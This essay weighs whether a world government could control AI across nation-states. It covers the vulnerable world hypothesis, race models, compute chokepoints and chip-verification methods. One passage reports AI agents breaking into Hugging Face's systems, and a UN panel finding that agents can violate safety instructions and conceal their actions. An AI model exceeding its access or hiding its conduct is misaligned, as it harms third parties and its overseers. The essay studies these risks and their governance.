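# Could a World Government Enforce Control of AI Across Nation-States?

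## What a world government is, and what controlling AI would ask of it

A world government is a single political authority over all humankind that can make binding laws and enforce them. None has ever existed. Rulers and philosophers have proposed one since antiquity, often to end war, and some writers now cite artificial intelligence (AI) as another reason. In *The controversial case for a world government*, the political scientist Koenig-Archibugi lists the dangers of AI with climate change and pandemics as problems that need international cooperation, and argues that the weakness of existing international bodies is a reason to reconsider a world state.

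Several companies are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work. Such a system could do enormous harm if its makers misused it or lost control of it. A country can forbid this work within its borders, but it has no authority over laboratories elsewhere. States claim sovereignty, which is final authority within their territory, so they can usually only persuade, bargain with or threaten one another. Whether an authority above them could do better depends on what kind of authority it was and what it would have to control.

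### World government and its neighbours

Theorists disagree about how much power a world government would need. The plainest version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) is the philosopher John Rawls's, a single regime with the legal powers that central governments normally have. The international lawyer Richard Falk asked for more: compulsory third-party settlement of all disputes under law, complete disarmament of states, a global legislature with the means of enforcement, and some central leadership. The international relations theorist Alexander Wendt asked for less. His world state needs a procedure for making binding choices and the ability to command a collective response to threats, but countries could keep their armies and local politics, and no single leader would need to have the last word. Wendt's version matters for AI because controlling AI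 would not obviously require a world authority over schools or pensions.

Global governance is a much wider term than world government. It covers all the rules and bodies, with or without power to compel, through which states manage shared problems. Examples include postal treaties, the World Health Organization and meetings of central bankers. The legal scholar Anne-Marie Slaughter uses the term more narrowly, for regulation "without coercion" in which national regulators, judges and police forces work through networks with their foreign counterparts.

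In a confederation, states pool certain tasks but stay sovereign, and members can often leave. In a federation, the members give a central government final authority over some subjects and keep authority over the rest. The central government legislates for citizens directly. A worldwide federation would therefore be a world government, unlike a worldwide confederation. Under hegemony, one state dominates the others and may get its way almost everywhere, but they remain legally independent, and no shared constitution obliges them to obey it.

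In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Bostrom (2005) introduced the more abstract idea of a singleton, which is any world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". A singleton can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine that nobody was able to thwart, or even a moral code that enough people adopted and enforced on one another. All of these would be able to solve global coordination problems such as arms races.

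Bostrom treats world government as one type of singleton among many, so a singleton could arise without anybody founding a government. A world government that had legal authority over everyone but no means of subduing a rebellious great power would not meet Bostrom's definition of a singleton.

### A short history of the idea

Dante gave the clearest version of the medieval argument in *De Monarchia*, written around 1309 to 1313. He reasoned that when two rulers of equal rank disagree, neither can judge the other, so they need a third with wider jurisdiction over both. Appeals must eventually end, and Dante argued that they should end with a universal monarch, who would have no motive for conquest because he would already possess everything.

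According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the system of sovereign states had taken hold in Europe by the mid-seventeenth century, and the idea of a universal monarch had lost much of its appeal. In 1651, Thomas Hobbes argued that individuals must submit to a sovereign to escape a life of misery, but that states need not do the same. He reasoned that anarchy among states is easier for ordinary people to bear than anarchy among individuals, because states protect their subjects' industry. He considered leagues between states lawful and useful for as long as they lasted.

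The Abbé de Saint-Pierre's plan of 1713 would have bound the princes of Europe in a permanent federation, with a congress to judge their disputes. If a prince broke the treaty or defied a ruling, he would become a public enemy, and all the other members would arm and attack him together, sharing the cost. The federation would have had no army beyond those of its members. Jean-Jacques Rousseau found the plan perfectly rational but did not expect the princes to accept it. He thought that only a revolution could bring it about, and that the revolution might do more harm at once than the federation would prevent over centuries.

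In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant proposed a weaker union than Saint-Pierre had. His federation of free states would keep the peace among its members without acquiring any power like that of a state. He thought a world republic was the rational goal, but he saw no prospect of one and feared that a single universal power would end in despotism. Koenig-Archibugi sees key elements of Kant's scheme in the founding charters of the United Nations and other international bodies, and attributes their lack of central enforcement to it.

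The atomic bomb revived interest in the stronger version. In 1946 Albert Einstein called for a world government that would settle conflicts between nations by judicial decision and have "the sole disposition of offensive weapons". The British philosopher Bertrand Russell argued in the same period that an international government would need a monopoly on atomic bombs and the other major weapons, so that no state could resist it. For a few years the idea was close to mainstream politics in the United States, and in 1949 six states applied for a convention to amend the US Constitution so that the country could join a world federal government. The Cold War ended that prospect. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, and treated Western schemes for world federation as attempts to impose American capitalism. Scholars later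 turned from world government to global governance. One of them, Thomas Weiss, came to regret the change because voluntary networks seemed to him plainly inadequate for global problems.

### Four hard cases

The United Nations (UN) is the existing body that comes closest to the definition, and it has more formal power than people often suppose. Under the United Nations Charter, the General Assembly, where every member has one vote, can discuss almost anything but can only recommend what states should do. Article 2 bars the organisation from intervening in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction, except for enforcement under Chapter VII. That chapter gives enforcement powers to the Security Council, which has fifteen member states. Once the Council determines that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, it may decide on measures short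 of force, such as cutting off trade, transport, communications and diplomatic relations. If it considers those inadequate, it may use air, sea or land forces. Article 25 obliges all UN members to carry out the Council's decisions.

The veto takes away much of this. Except on procedural questions, a decision needs nine votes, and any one of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can defeat it by voting against it. A permanent member that dislikes a resolution but does not want to block it can abstain, according to the United Nations' *Vote and Majority Required*, and the resolution passes if nine others support it. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from Council votes on peaceful settlement but not from votes on coercion, so a permanent member can veto measures against itself. The Charter also does not give the Council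 an army. Members promise to supply forces on terms that they have yet to negotiate and ratify, and they carry out the Council's decisions themselves, much as Saint-Pierre's princes would have done. The UN thus has something like a government's power in matters of war and peace only over states other than the five permanent members, and only when those five permit it.

The European Union is somewhere between a confederation and a federation. Its laws and its court's rulings bind its members, but it relies on national police and courts for most enforcement, and members may leave. It covers only part of one continent, but it shows that sovereign states can accept law made above the national level.

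A worldwide treaty with its own inspectors is harder to classify. The inspectors verify whether each party is keeping the agreement, but the classification depends on who decides what happens after they find a violation. If they report to the governments, which then decide what to do, the treaty remains an agreement among sovereign states, however intrusive the inspections. If the treaty body could close a facility over the host country's objections, and that country had no lawful way to withdraw, the body would be a world government for a single subject.

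An AI might also enforce the rules. Bostrom imagines a superintelligent machine that people would hardly notice in daily life, because it would only guarantee security or some other minimal background condition. That machine would be a singleton. Whether it would also be a world government depends on who writes the rules. If an elected world assembly made the law and the machine enforced it, the machine would be the assembly's police force. If the machine chose the rules itself and no human body could change them, it would have a government's power without being a political authority in any ordinary sense.

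### What there is to control

Here, control of AI means the power of public authorities to limit who builds or runs dangerous AI systems, and to stop those who break the limits. This differs from the technical problem of making an AI system do what its operators intend, which could remain unsolved even if a government controlled every AI company.

To limit who builds advanced AI, an authority needs to find the developers and withhold something they need. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that the best candidate is compute, the processing power used to train and run AI systems. Compute comes from physical chips, which an authority can withhold, whereas data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy and share. Engineers measure the compute used to train a model in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single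 steps of arithmetic, so a law can set a numerical limit. Training the most capable systems takes thousands of specialised chips in one place, which makes the work hard to hide, and very few companies can produce the chips.

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by a research group that collects data on the industry, shows how few companies are involved in making these chips. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and a few others design them. Most of these companies send their designs to one manufacturer, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which Epoch AI estimates controls about 90% of the world's most advanced chip fabrication. Three companies (Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron) make most of the fast memory that goes into each chip. One firm, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

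The finished chips go into data centres that are hard to overlook. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* puts the one at New Carlisle in the United States first, with about 1,037 megawatts of computing capacity in November 2026. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI has no right to enter these sites, so it finds them through company announcements, building permits and satellite images, and sometimes estimates their power from the cooling equipment visible outside. Sites below 100 megawatts are harder to find.

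A few governments already use these chokepoints without any authority above them. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and with several allies it also controls exports of the machines and components for making them. But Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought computing power equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million of Nvidia's H100 chips into China, with a middle estimate of 660,000, or roughly a third of all the compute in the country. China also produces its own chips through Huawei, although Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Huawei's expected output for 2026 at less than 4% of Nvidia's, measured in computing power. Controls on large data centres would also miss any dangerous systems that need little compute. Sastry and colleagues give the example of specialised military AI, and they warn that better algorithms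 and hardware could weaken such controls over time.

The veto is also a problem because most AI chips are in the United States and China. Since 2022, by Epoch AI's count, 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Epoch AI also found that five American companies held 71% of the total at the end of 2025. In principle, the Security Council could declare a reckless AI project a threat to the peace and order every country to stop supplying it with chips. It could do this to Brazil or Japan, but the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, could each veto an order against itself.

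### Six possible arrangements

If the current UN cannot control AI, something else would have to. The alternatives differ in who sets the limits on AI and what happens to a state that ignores them.

| Arrangement | Who limits AI | What a defiant state faces |
|---|---|---|
| General world government | One authority with broad powers over all countries | Compulsion under world law |
| World authority for AI alone | One body with the final say on dangerous AI; states stay sovereign in other matters | Compulsion, in that one field |
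| Several-bloc world | A few authorities, each governing or leading many countries, with nothing above them | Compulsion or pressure inside its bloc; bargaining or force between blocs |
| Joint rule by two powers | The two strongest states, today the United States and China | Pressure from both, unless it is one of the two |
| Government that grows out of an AI project | The company or state that first builds overwhelmingly powerful AI | Whatever the holder of that AI decides |
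| Agreements among sovereign states | The parties to each treaty | Sanctions or force by other states, if they choose to act |

"Multi-world-government" here means a scenario in which more than one top authority rules or leads many countries, namely the several-bloc world or joint rule by two powers. People sometimes use the phrase, but it is not an established term. Taken literally, it contradicts itself, because two governments of the whole world could not both have the final say.

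A world government could grow out of an AI project without a treaty or founding convention, but its makers would need a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead in technology and other power large enough to let them dominate the world. Bostrom considers a singleton a plausible result of such a lead, since the leader could use its superiority to stop everyone else from catching up.

One of the six can turn into another. Two powers that policed everyone else's data centres for long enough might begin to act as a single authority. A treaty among sovereign states would become a world authority for AI if its members gave up the right to withdraw and provided its inspectors with the means to shut down a data centre.

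## The argument that one authority would make AI easier to control

The case for placing one authority above all states, at least where AI is concerned, has four premises:

1. Dangerous AI built anywhere can harm people everywhere.
2. Competing states have reasons to build such AI, or to tolerate companies that build it.
3. When one state or company holds back, the others carry on.
4. Only an authority that can bind every state removes the incentive to defect, which means to race ahead while others hold back.

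Anyone who accepts all four claims should expect AI to be easier to control under one authority than under many. They might still not want such an authority, because one strong enough to control AI could itself be dangerous.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), made the argument for technology as a whole. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

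Bostrom uses nuclear weapons to explain what he means by luck. When the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, he could not know how hard a bomb would be to make. It turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough. Governments could have closed every physics department, but other people would have rediscovered the method, and a few of them would have used it on cities.

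The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

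- Governments have limited means of preventive policing. They cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
- Global governance is limited. The world has no dependable way to solve coordination problems between states when vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have diverse motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

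He distinguishes four types of vulnerability, each with an imaginary example.

| Type | Example | How devastation comes about | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | "Easy nukes" | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people are enough | Very effective policing in every country |
| Type-2a | "Safe first strike" | Powerful actors gain by using destructive technology | Global governance that can restrain states |
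| Type-2b | "Worse global warming" | Many actors each gain by doing a little damage | Global governance that makes every state do its part |
| Type-0 | "Surprising strangelets" (a physics experiment that destroys the planet) | A technology has a hidden danger, and even well-coordinated actors go ahead | More caution, if everyone with access is cautious |

During the Cold War, each superpower could hit back after a surprise attack, largely because the other could not find its missile submarines. In his "safe first strike" example, Bostrom imagines that submarines were easy to track and missile launches were hard to detect. Whoever struck first would then have destroyed the other side and survived fairly unharmed. Fear of the other's first strike could have been enough to start a war that neither side wanted. Bostrom names AI among the technologies that might create such a situation.

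Another of Bostrom's examples is closer to the fear that developers could lose control of AI. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and calculations showed that it would not. Bostrom supposes that the calculations had instead shown a 1% chance, and that settling the question would have taken ten years. The leaders of the American bomb project would have wanted to wait but feared that Germany would not. He classes this as Type-2a because rivalry would have pushed them to take the risk. AI developers who fear both an accident and a competitor are in much the same position.

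Bostrom writes that with effective global governance, "the solution becomes trivial". The authority would forbid every state to use the technology destructively. In the nuclear case, it would order all weapons dismantled and send inspectors with as much access as they needed, or it might keep an arsenal of its own as a buffer against any breakout. The solution is trivial partly by definition, since effective governance here means the ability to secure cooperation even from states with strong reasons to defect. Creating that ability is the difficult part, and Bostrom says little about how to do it. In theory, a superpower dominant enough to impose a solution in an emergency would also suffice, so his argument does not require a world government founded by consent.

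Bostrom does not conclude that the world should create such an authority. He considers the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He mentions that a world government could become a single point of failure and that guarding against lone attackers might require constant surveillance of everyone. He does not say whether the protection would outweigh these drawbacks.

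In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson wrote that he had yet to see a data series showing that small groups were becoming able to do more damage, whether with guns, germs or computer hacking. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who held that a person working alone cannot kill more people today than one could 200 or 2,000 years ago. Hanson also warned that extreme cases make bad policy, because unlikely disasters that call for more governance are hard to weigh against unlikely disasters that call for less. He thought Bostrom should have looked for new disadvantages of governance as well as new advantages.

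Hanson was writing in 2018, before AI agents could break into other organisations' systems. His demand for a trend is also aimed at the "easy nukes" type of danger. It has little force against concerns about an arms race between states, where a few very capable actors do the damage. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) gives a reason why a past without disasters should offer little reassurance. Nielsen, a physicist, imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands made of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Its inhabitants would hardly know fire, but once they had learned enough chemistry, one of them could start a blaze that spread across the sands and burned everything in its path.

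Nielsen does not claim that Earth is like this. He places Bostrom's view at one end of a continuum and a "Friendly World Hypothesis" at the other, which holds that such ruinous capabilities are extremely unlikely to appear even if the world stays semi-anarchic. He implicitly believed in the friendly end for most of his life, and now takes the other seriously. How much governance of technology people think necessary depends largely on where they stand between the two.

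### Whether the danger crosses borders

Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online platform for AI developers, according to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026). Agents are programs that carry out tasks independently on a user's behalf. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up in 2025, devoted its first brief to the incident. In the panel's announcement of the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), co-chair Yoshua Bengio explained that people could lose control of an AI system if it had a goal its makers did not intend, could pursue that goal, and worked in surroundings that let it do so. He said that a real system outside the laboratory had now met all three conditions.

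The panel's immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. Its more serious lesson was that current training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly violate safety instructions and conceal what they do. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not take the uncertainty as evidence that these systems will stay controllable. It also warned that a local failure could spread across national borders, and suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security.

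The incident only partly supports the first premise. It shows that a failure at one company can harm another organisation that had no say in the matter. Harm to people everywhere is still a projection, and no AI system has done damage close to the scale in Bostrom's definition.

*The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) argues that the panel treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery and neglected an established remedy, corporate liability. On this account, AI is like other products that careless companies release, and a country could deal with it through its own courts. But a company can be careless with a system that is also hard to control, and the panel found evidence of both. Liability also works best after the harm is done and when a court can reach the company, so it would do little for the victims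 of a catastrophe or for a country threatened by a foreign laboratory.

Other sceptics doubt that AI will become powerful enough, soon enough, to matter in this way. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report several such doubts in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, although they consider the danger serious. One is that even brilliant ideas must pass through procurement and production before they change anything. The political scientist James Fearon argues that states could protect their nuclear forces with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome, and other analysts expect spying to erase any lead. Rendall and colleagues answer that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis. Fearon's argument also concerns one state's dominance over others, so it is less reassuring about an AI system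 that escapes its makers.

### Why rivals cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to show why the builders of dangerous AI might not be careful, even though a catastrophe would harm them too.

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. A high *µ* means skill matters much more than risk-taking. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team does not mind who wins. If *e* is 1, it considers a rival's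 success as bad as a disaster.

The paper then looks for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster. The gain and loss balance when *s* = *µ*/(*en*). The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero if *µ* is at least *en*.

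The authors also work out what happens when each team knows only its own capability and when everyone's capability is public. With enmity at its maximum of 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams, *µ* = 1 | Five teams, *µ* = 1 | Two teams, *µ* = 2 | Five teams, *µ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 33% | 67% |
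| Everybody's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

Surprisingly, the danger also rises when teams know each other's capabilities. The leading team can see how close the second-place team is and gives up as much safety as it must to stay ahead. A world body that published every project's progress but could not restrain anyone might therefore make a race more dangerous.

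A lone team would have no competitors, so in the model it would take every precaution. This is the model's strongest support for a single authority. But lowering enmity between teams can achieve as much. With two ignorant teams and *µ* = 1, halving enmity cuts the chance of disaster from 50% to zero, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing technology and merging projects. Armstrong and colleagues also assume that teams know how much risk they are taking. A world authority could go ahead with a dangerous project because it looked safe, as in Bostrom's Type-0 cases.

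A newer model, by the economist Gan (2026), separates two reasons for AI companies to hurry. Each company wants the commercial prize for arriving first, and each bears only part of the danger that its own speed adds. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* considers three companies that each decide how much of their compute to spend on making AI more capable, in the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen for their joint benefit, they would take 69 months, and the chance would be about 4%. The 18 months and the 75% are illustrative inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The model's own result is the large gap between racing and the common rule, and the size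 of that gap depends on those inputs.

States have a further motive, because some leaders believe that the first country to build superintelligence could dominate the rest. Rendall and colleagues cite a US congressional commission that in 2024 recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach human-level AI first. A government may also tolerate a risky domestic company because it fears a foreign one. Amodei (2026), the head of the AI company Anthropic, makes a similar argument for building AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, where he says that declining to build it may simply leave the technology to authoritarian powers.

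The race may be partly imaginary. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and they warn that the United States could provoke the contest it fears. If so, a change in American policy might do more to prevent a race than any new institution. But neither country can be sure of the other's plans, and a country that isn't racing now could start later. The second premise is right about states' incentives, even if states have so far acted on them unevenly.

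### What one company's restraint achieves

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing AI research. According to the statement, every company and country faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

In November, Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks, while its other research continued. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that this postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though the forecasters think their model slightly underestimates the effect.

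The company also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable AI. Lifland estimates that keeping this up throughout the period of rapid progress would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model of AI progress and finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The gain from waiting is modest because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

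These figures are better evidence about mild measures than about restraint in general. A company that stopped all its research would have a larger effect, at least until its rivals caught up. Gan's model addresses that case more directly. In it, when one company adopts the slower common pace, its rivals slow down too, but only part of the way, so the industry gets only part of the safety that a rule for everyone would bring. The third premise is therefore too strong if it means that restraint by one actor achieves nothing, but it is correct in the narrower sense that such restraint does not stop the others.

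A voluntary agreement may not close the gap. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia joined in September 2026, commits them to safety controls and audits, but it contains no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan expects companies to race as fast as before because each still gains as much by speeding up, although the audits could reduce risk in other ways.

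One government can impose a common rule on all the companies in its territory, so nothing so far requires an authority above the state. The problem becomes international when there is a foreign competitor. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and that the American lead over China is much shorter than that. Lifland proposes a negotiated deal between countries, and anyone defending the fourth premise has to show why such a deal would not be enough.

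### Ten states or one authority

A short calculation shows the appeal of a single authority. Suppose *n* states each have the chips and expertise for a dangerous AI project, and each has a yearly chance *p* of failing to stop one. If one failure anywhere is enough for disaster, the yearly chance of disaster is the chance that at least one state fails, which is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The table assumes *p* is 2%.

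| Independent authorities | Chance of at least one failure in a year | In ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Ten | 18.3% | 86.7% |
| Three | 5.9% | 45.5% |
| One | 2% | 18.3% |

The formula assumes that failures are independent, but real ones often would not be. States that relied on the same flawed detection software would tend to fail in the same year. If they always failed together, ten states would have the same 2% yearly risk as one. Neighbours may also catch what the host government misses. A project in one country might have to evade both the local police and foreign intelligence services, whereas if a world authority missed it, no other government would be there to catch it.

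The assumption that a single authority would be as competent as each separate state is even more doubtful. It would still have to watch all the laboratories and data centres that ten states watched before, so it could fail more than 2% of the time. If its chance of missing a project in each former state remained 2%, and the misses were independent, its chance of missing at least one would still be 18.3%. Unification lowers the risk only if it improves enforcement or weakens the motives to cheat.

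Some states would also be much laxer than others. Suppose nine have a yearly risk of 0.5% and the tenth has 15%. The total yearly risk is 18.7%, nearly all of it from the tenth. Bringing that state up to the others' standard would reduce the total to 4.9% without merging any governments. A world authority could force the improvement, but money, training or pressure might also achieve it.

The number of states matters less today than the formula implies, because most AI compute is in the United States and China. If the formula includes only those two, the yearly risk at *p* = 2% is about 4%, and merging them would lower it to 2%. The case for one authority would be stronger if many more countries gained the means to build dangerous AI.

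### Other ways to remove the incentive to defect

States could instead control AI by treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to restrict large training runs and dangerous research, with verification because the parties do not trust one another. Members would remain sovereign, so a defender of world authority can answer that one may later refuse inspection or leave, perhaps when it has the most to gain from breaking the agreement. Bostrom adds that negotiations can drag on for decades, while protection may be needed soon after a danger is noticed. But that worry applies even more to founding a world government, which would also take negotiation unless someone imposed it.

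Countries could also act separately through their markets. Aguirre (2026), in a *Statement* for the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, urges every country to license AI systems before development and release, and to exclude companies that fail basic safety requirements. A company that needs customers abroad would have a strong reason to comply, but a secret military project would not, because it has no customers to lose.

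In Gan's model, if every company published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear all the danger its research added. They would then slow to the coordinated pace without an authority to make them. This is compatible with the finding that knowledge makes races worse, because Armstrong and colleagues let teams see one another's position without sharing the underlying advances. As Gan notes, real companies publish late and keep some research private. Full openness would also give dangerous capabilities to anyone with enough compute, which could turn a race between a few developers into something nearer "easy nukes".

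Defensive technology offers a way to live with dangerous inventions instead of preventing them. Bostrom himself supports differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, such as better monitoring of disease outbreaks. Nielsen thinks this has much in common with "d/acc", the software developer Vitalik Buterin's programme to make market incentives favour defence. Markets supply too little protection because people who pay for safety don't receive all its benefits. Nielsen therefore suggests new financial instruments and perhaps a tax on the dangers that AI companies create. A state could levy such a tax without a higher authority, but its companies would then face costs that foreign rivals avoided.

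In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Ćirković proposes adding two measures to Bostrom's policing and global governance. The first is to map possible technologies and find the dangerous ones before anyone builds them. The second is to try to reduce the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would want to destroy civilisation. He suspects that totalitarian regimes and ideologies radicalise many of them, so a harsh system of control could create some of the people it was meant to catch.

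These alternatives weaken the word "only" in the fourth premise, but a determined state could exploit a gap in each. Defence does not depend on that state's consent, but, as Bostrom points out, it fails wherever attack keeps the advantage even after both sides have fully developed their technology. Better software and faster vaccines could blunt many attacks that use AI. Nobody yet knows what would protect people from a superintelligence that its makers could not control, and that defence would have to work before anyone built one.

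## What enforcement would require

To enforce a limit on AI, an authority would have to set a rule that it can check, detect breaches, find out who is responsible, and make them stop. A world government would have legal powers that cooperating states lack, such as a right to enter any building on Earth. But it would depend on the same satellites, chips and inspectors, so some of the difficulties would remain.

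### Setting a rule that inspectors can check

Inspectors cannot check compliance with a ban on "dangerous AI" before a system is trained, because nobody can reliably predict what it will be able to do. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes limiting training compute instead, and points out that tests of a model's abilities miss dangers that nobody thought to test for. Compute is only a rough guide to danger, but inspectors can measure it, and a limit applies before the system exists.

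In principle, an authority can prevent training runs above a given size by limiting how many chips anyone may use together without supervision. One of Nvidia's H100 chips can perform about 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOP) a second. At 40% of that speed, 10,000 H100s can perform about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days.

Proposals differ widely on how much compute a training run should be allowed to use. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight plans for controlling AI through its hardware. Four of them would ban training above a set level of compute: one at 10^24 FLOP, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27. This thousandfold range reflects how little anyone knows about how much compute makes training dangerous. The strictest plan, the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues,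 2025), would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100s outside a monitored site.

Developers could also stay below the limit and still build something powerful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists several ways, such as giving an existing model a little extra training, training a small model to imitate a larger one, or letting a finished model use more compute for each answer.

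A world legislature could revise a compute threshold without asking every country to ratify the change. This is a modest advantage, because treaty members can delegate the same power to a committee. The European Commission, for example, can already change the compute threshold in the EU's AI Act without a new law. Choosing the right threshold is a scientific problem, and a world government would be no better at solving it.

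### Detecting a breach

Inspectors would have to watch the chips they know about, make sure that new chips come under supervision, and search for hidden ones.

For known chips, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method called compute accounting. The operator of a data centre keeps a log of what its chips have done. Inspectors rerun a sample of this work in a separate data centre that all sides trust, and check whether they get the same results. If the verified work accounts for nearly all the hours that the chips were available, too little time remains for a secret training run. The trusted data centre would be hard to create, because rivals would have to trust it with their secrets. If compute accounting failed, inspectors could have the chips switched off and check that they stayed off.

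New chips are easier to track because few factories make them. A registry could record each chip from manufacture to destruction. Servers at known locations would confirm where a chip is by sending it coded challenges and timing its replies. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves the chip is nearby, unless somebody has extracted its secret key and is using it to answer from another machine.

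Ansari rates 20 such mechanisms by how close they are to use. The table combines some of these ratings with judgements from Scher and Thiergart and from *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025).

| Method | What it can reveal | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | How many chips a site has and whether they leave | Usable now, but labour-intensive |
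| Cloud companies' records | Which customers use many chips at once | Usable now if the company cooperates |
| Power data and satellite images | Large data centres | Usable now, but weak for small sites |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and spying | Almost any kind of breach | Usable now, with uncertain results |
| Chip registry | Who should have each chip | Needs engineering but no new science |
| Timed location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Software version needs only engineering; tamper-resistant version needs research |
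| Secure device added to existing chips | What a chip is doing | Under two years to design and test one version |
| Compute meter inside the chip | How much work a chip has done | 18 months to 4 years of development, then about 4 years to become widespread |

Baker and colleagues think that states could eventually combine six largely independent layers of checks: security features in chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Each might expose a breach that the others missed. But Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

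Hidden chips are the weakest point in enforcement. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace many of the others, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. But knowing who owns the chips is not enough to locate them. The sites Epoch AI has located hold only 15% of the total, though it looked only for the largest sites.

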